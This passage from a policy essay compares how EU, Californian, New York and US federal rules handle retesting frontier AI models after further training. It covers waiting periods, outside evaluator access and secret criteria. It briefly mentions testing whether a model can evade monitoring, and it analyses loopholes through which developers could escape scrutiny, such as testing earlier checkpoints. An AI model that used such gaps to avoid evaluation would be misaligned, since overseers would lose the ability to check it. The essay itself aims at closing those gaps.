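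Pachocki had already acknowledged most of these weaknesses, including that perplexity does not capture the effects of post-training, and he proposed using it alongside other measures, so he and Kaplan disagree less than it seems. Kaplan prefers ability scores after post-training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors inside the companies. A developer could use loss as an early warning and these tests as the actual limit, though someone would still have to choose the thresholds.

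Amodei would leave the release decision to a qualified government agency. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for a law on the most advanced developers. They include risk assessments whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. Judging by the training figures Kaplan disclosed, a cap of 10²⁶ operations would not have affected most of the Claude models released in 2026.

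Amodei also wants developers to have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reported that Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait and has postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Fourteen days is just about enough for one full run of METR's time-horizon test. Sixty to 90 days would allow time for human trials and for a second round if the first gave a surprising result.

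Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining begins. It also objects that the company alone decides which work counts as safety research and is exempt from the wait. Evaluators working inside the company could check both, and Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators.

It is less clear when the waiting period should start. Anthropic counts its 14 days from the end of training, but its staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview during post-training, six weeks before the announcement. Unless the rule also covers unfinished checkpoints, a developer could use one to help build the next model before the waiting period starts.

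## What laws and government testing require when a model changes

Governments differ most on whether a company must retest a model after training it further. The EU has detailed rules on this, California leaves most of the decision to the company, and the US federal government keeps its criteria secret.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 (New York's RAISE Act is similar) | US Executive Order 14409 |
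|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary, but supports a law enforceable since August | California's in force; New York's starts in January 2027 | Voluntary |
| Changes that trigger a new assessment | Any that materially weaken the case for the model's safety | A substantial modification triggers a new report, but not necessarily new tests | Not specified |
| Internal versions | Covered, mostly by lighter tests | Regular risk summaries to the state | Covered if the developer volunteers them |
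| Access for outsiders | Required, with exceptions; usually at least 20 business days | Not required | Government access for up to 30 days |
| Publication | Full report to the regulator by release; public summary where necessary | Public report by release | Not required |

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks. Companies can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply, although following it isn't conclusive proof. The Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed it.

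Under the Code, companies run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points they choose based on, for example, time, training compute or stage of development. They must also complete a full assessment before putting the model on the EU market, and again if they have reason to think something has "materially undermined" their case for its safety.

The Code's examples of changes that can require a company to reassess a model include further post-training, new tools, more computing power at the time of use, and better testing methods. A company may therefore have to reassess a model whose weights haven't changed, which makes sense given how much a larger token budget can raise the same model's scores. If the company changes the model deliberately, it must finish any new assessment before customers get the changed version. It must also update its report on its most capable models every six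 months, with exceptions such as when nothing has changed or a more capable model is less than a month away.

Companies must also include a safety margin for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test. The Code has no formula for the margin, so a company could defend either the 40-hour or the 67-hour limit in the earlier worked example.

Internal versions count as part of the model, and a company may keep developing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. But the fixed deadline for the full assessment is the market release. Staff could use a strong checkpoint for weeks on the basis of the lighter tests alone, unless those tests or other evidence gave a reason to look more closely.

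#### Outside evaluators and a possible loophole

Companies must bring in qualified independent evaluators for the full assessment and give them suitable access, including to a helpful-only version of the model where appropriate. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code requires "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what this means in practice.

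After release, companies must give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market. They generally can't delay these evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. These are better terms than METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI could legally have blocked some of METR's conclusions.

Companies can skip the outside evaluators if they can't find qualified ones after an early search, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. To qualify as similarly safe, the new version must score no higher on quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. This condition could be far too easy to meet when the older model's scores are already at or near the maximum. Mythos Preview had a perfect score on Cybench, for example, so no later version could score higher.

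The Code partly guards against this by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks and a wide margin for measurement error, and by denying the exemption to a company that has other reasons to expect a material increase in risk. A company acting in good faith therefore couldn't rely on Cybench alone, or call two checkpoints equally safe just because ten attempts at each range showed no significant difference.

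#### What the regulator sees

Companies must give the Commission's AI Office a full report by the day of release. The office can allow up to 15 more business days if it receives an interim report first. The full report has to compare scores across versions of the model, a comparison that would have prevented much of the confusion over Mythos Preview. Companies have to publish only a summary, and only to the extent needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

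Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. These estimates would be good evidence on whether outsiders notice gains before developers expect them. But companies send them to the AI Office as part of their safety frameworks, and the public sees at most a summary of those frameworks.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs'* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the office is enforcing rules that rely on companies' own definitions. Companies decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and she says they don't have to disclose these choices as decisions. This seems truer for the public than for the regulator. The Code requires companies to explain in the full report their decision to proceed, and to keep a record of other key decisions in case the AI Office asks for it.

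The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some of the requests covered independent evaluations and monitoring after release. (A law firm article on Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.)

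If a company's answers aren't good enough, the EU AI Office can run its own tests on the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the company must then provide access, which can include source code, or face fines. Companies with models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

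### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so further training alone can bring a model under the law. Most of the law's safety duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk. Each company explains in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so two companies could give similar models the same amount of extra training and only one might have to publish a new report.

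Large developers must send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before its announcement, so a model can go from first internal use to release between two summaries. The law doesn't require developers to give outsiders access to their models. They only have to describe how they use third-party evaluators and how much those evaluators took part.

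New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires companies to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Congress could still override parts of both laws. In June, the law firm Pillsbury described a draft federal bill that would temporarily preempt certain state AI laws.

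### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the federal order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

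The review period therefore ends when the first partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, so a 30-day review would have had to start by 8 March. "Up to" also makes 30 days a maximum, so a developer could offer three days without contradicting the order.

An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order doesn't cover what happens if a developer trains the model further during or after the review. It doesn't require anyone to publish results, and it expressly rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence.

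CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finalised the detailed framework in August but hasn't released it. The framework may cover later versions of a model, but outsiders can't check.

People also dispute how voluntary the arrangement is. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days during the two months of drafting. OpenAI also limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. A company that saw this might reasonably hesitate to decline a voluntary review.

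### Access by agreement

AISI has no legal power to demand a model. It relies on agreements with developers, who decide which checkpoint to provide and when, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

The main testing centre in the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Earlier agreements gave NIST access to "major new models" from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Access after release lets the government test the version customers have. But a checkpoint with a few more weeks of training might not count as a major new model.

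The agreements covered only some companies and didn't provide for public reporting. De Mooy writes that, days after the order, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its assessments. If that is right, the public can no longer compare the centre's results with developers' own.

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary commitment at a meeting with Trump. NPR reports that they promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. An auditor could review those practices without testing the model version that a company releases.

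The commitment also leaves open how independent the evaluator will be. Anthropic had already announced that staff from Accenture, a consulting firm, would evaluate its safety from inside the company. Accenture is also a business partner that promotes the use of Anthropic's AI tools. A firm that profits from selling a product has a reason to avoid embarrassing its maker, though this doesn't show that the evaluation will be weak.

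### A model tested in March and released in May

Suppose a large developer finishes testing a new model on 31 March 2027, trains it for five more weeks, and releases it to its first customers, in the US and Europe, on 5 May. It counts as a systemic-risk model in the EU and exceeds California's compute threshold, and the NSA would class it as covered.

Under the EU Code, the company must complete a full assessment before 5 May, but it may reuse any parts of the March work that are "still appropriate". If progress followed AISI's February trend, five weeks would lengthen a cyber time horizon by about 18%. If the gain were as large as the gap between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints, it would be about 60% to 80%. The company could plausibly argue that an 18% gain was immaterial, but it could hardly argue that for a gain of 60% or more. It can't know how large the gain is without testing the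 May version.

The Code doesn't clearly require outside evaluators to test the final weights. Its definition of a model includes the most advanced versions, which suggests that they should. But the safety margin has to allow for "capability improvements after the time of assessment", so the drafters evidently expected some testing to happen before training ended. A cautious company would run its quick tests on the May version and repeat the slow ones wherever scores had changed.

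The company normally couldn't use the March checkpoint to claim the "similarly safe" exemption. An earlier version can serve as the safe comparison only if the AI Office has received a report on it, and the company never released this one. If it had released the March version with a full report, it could have skipped outside evaluators for the May version as long as the scores had barely risen. The same five weeks of training could therefore get less outside scrutiny as an update than as part of a first release.

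In California, the company must publish a report by 5 May because the model is new. The report could use results from March, because the law doesn't require tests on the released weights. But the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the company would be unwise to present those results as measurements of the May version. If the March version were already public, the company's own criteria would determine whether it had to publish another report after five weeks of training. The requirements in New York would be much the same.

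The executive order fits this schedule badly. A 30-day period ending on 5 May starts on 5 April, after the March tests but with a month of training left. The government would test unfinished checkpoints throughout, unless the developer delayed the release. The order doesn't require the developer to hand over newer checkpoints, or the government to test them. AISI and the US testing centre would get the May version only if the developer agreed to provide it. The September commitment wouldn't clearly require any new test.

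### Fixed testing periods

Twenty business days are 28 calendar days, so the European and American periods are almost the same length. But the European period is a recommended minimum, meant to give testers enough time, while the American period is a maximum that protects developers from long delays.

The main argument for guaranteeing outside testers a minimum period with a model is that they have little bargaining power. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra. SecureBio narrowed its tests to fit, then got four days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms to evaluators and that only legal mandates would change this. A guaranteed period would let testers plan slow tests and rerun them when something broke.

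One argument against long evaluations is that they take up developers' staff time and can interfere with release schedules, as Charnock and colleagues note. Industry representatives made a similar argument against the 90-day draft, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. On AISI's trend, the leading cyber horizon grows by about 7% in 14 days, 16% in 30 and 55% in 90. A model that matched the trend when training ended would be well behind it after a 90-day wait, and defenders would have gone without the model during that time.

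A single period also can't suit every change. Twenty days would be too long for a small correction to a model's tone, and might be too short for a model with a capability no earlier one had. A fixed period may also encourage companies to submit an earlier checkpoint so that they can keep training during the test. In the imagined case, starting a 20-day test on the final weights would move the release from 5 May to 2 June. Starting it five weeks earlier would cause no delay, but the testers would be measuring an earlier version than the one released.

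A maximum review period limits how long officials can hold a model back. De Mooy argues that a review should end in release by default unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. Otherwise officials could extend the review indefinitely by asking for more time. It is still unclear when the 30 days start or what justifies an extension. A default release could, however, reward a developer for supplying a working model late. Starting the 30 days only when testers have usable access to the release candidate would remove most of that incentive.

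### Secret criteria

The federal government has good reasons to keep some of its tests secret. Semafor argues that the framework's real use is to give the government early knowledge of what is coming, which could help with both cyberattacks and defence. Developers could also train models on published test tasks, deliberately or not, which would make the scores much less meaningful.

These reasons apply to the tasks and some of the results, but much less to the rules about who must do what, and when. De Mooy points to export controls, under which the US government published thresholds such as the length of encryption keys but kept its assessment methods classified. She wants the government to publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the possible outcomes, and yearly figures on how many models it reviewed and how long the reviews took. A developer that doesn't know the standard can't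 predict whether its model will need a review, and will struggle to challenge a decision it thinks is wrong.

Secrecy also favours large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out when the White House previewed the framework, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published. A large company that has read the rules can plan its training and release dates around them, while a smaller one has to guess what they require.

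Semafor's other defence is that there may not be much to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. If so, publishing the framework might embarrass the government but would do little harm to security. At the least, officials could announce whether further training restarts the 30 days. This would let everyone know whether the government had examined the version on sale, without revealing anything about the tests to attackers.
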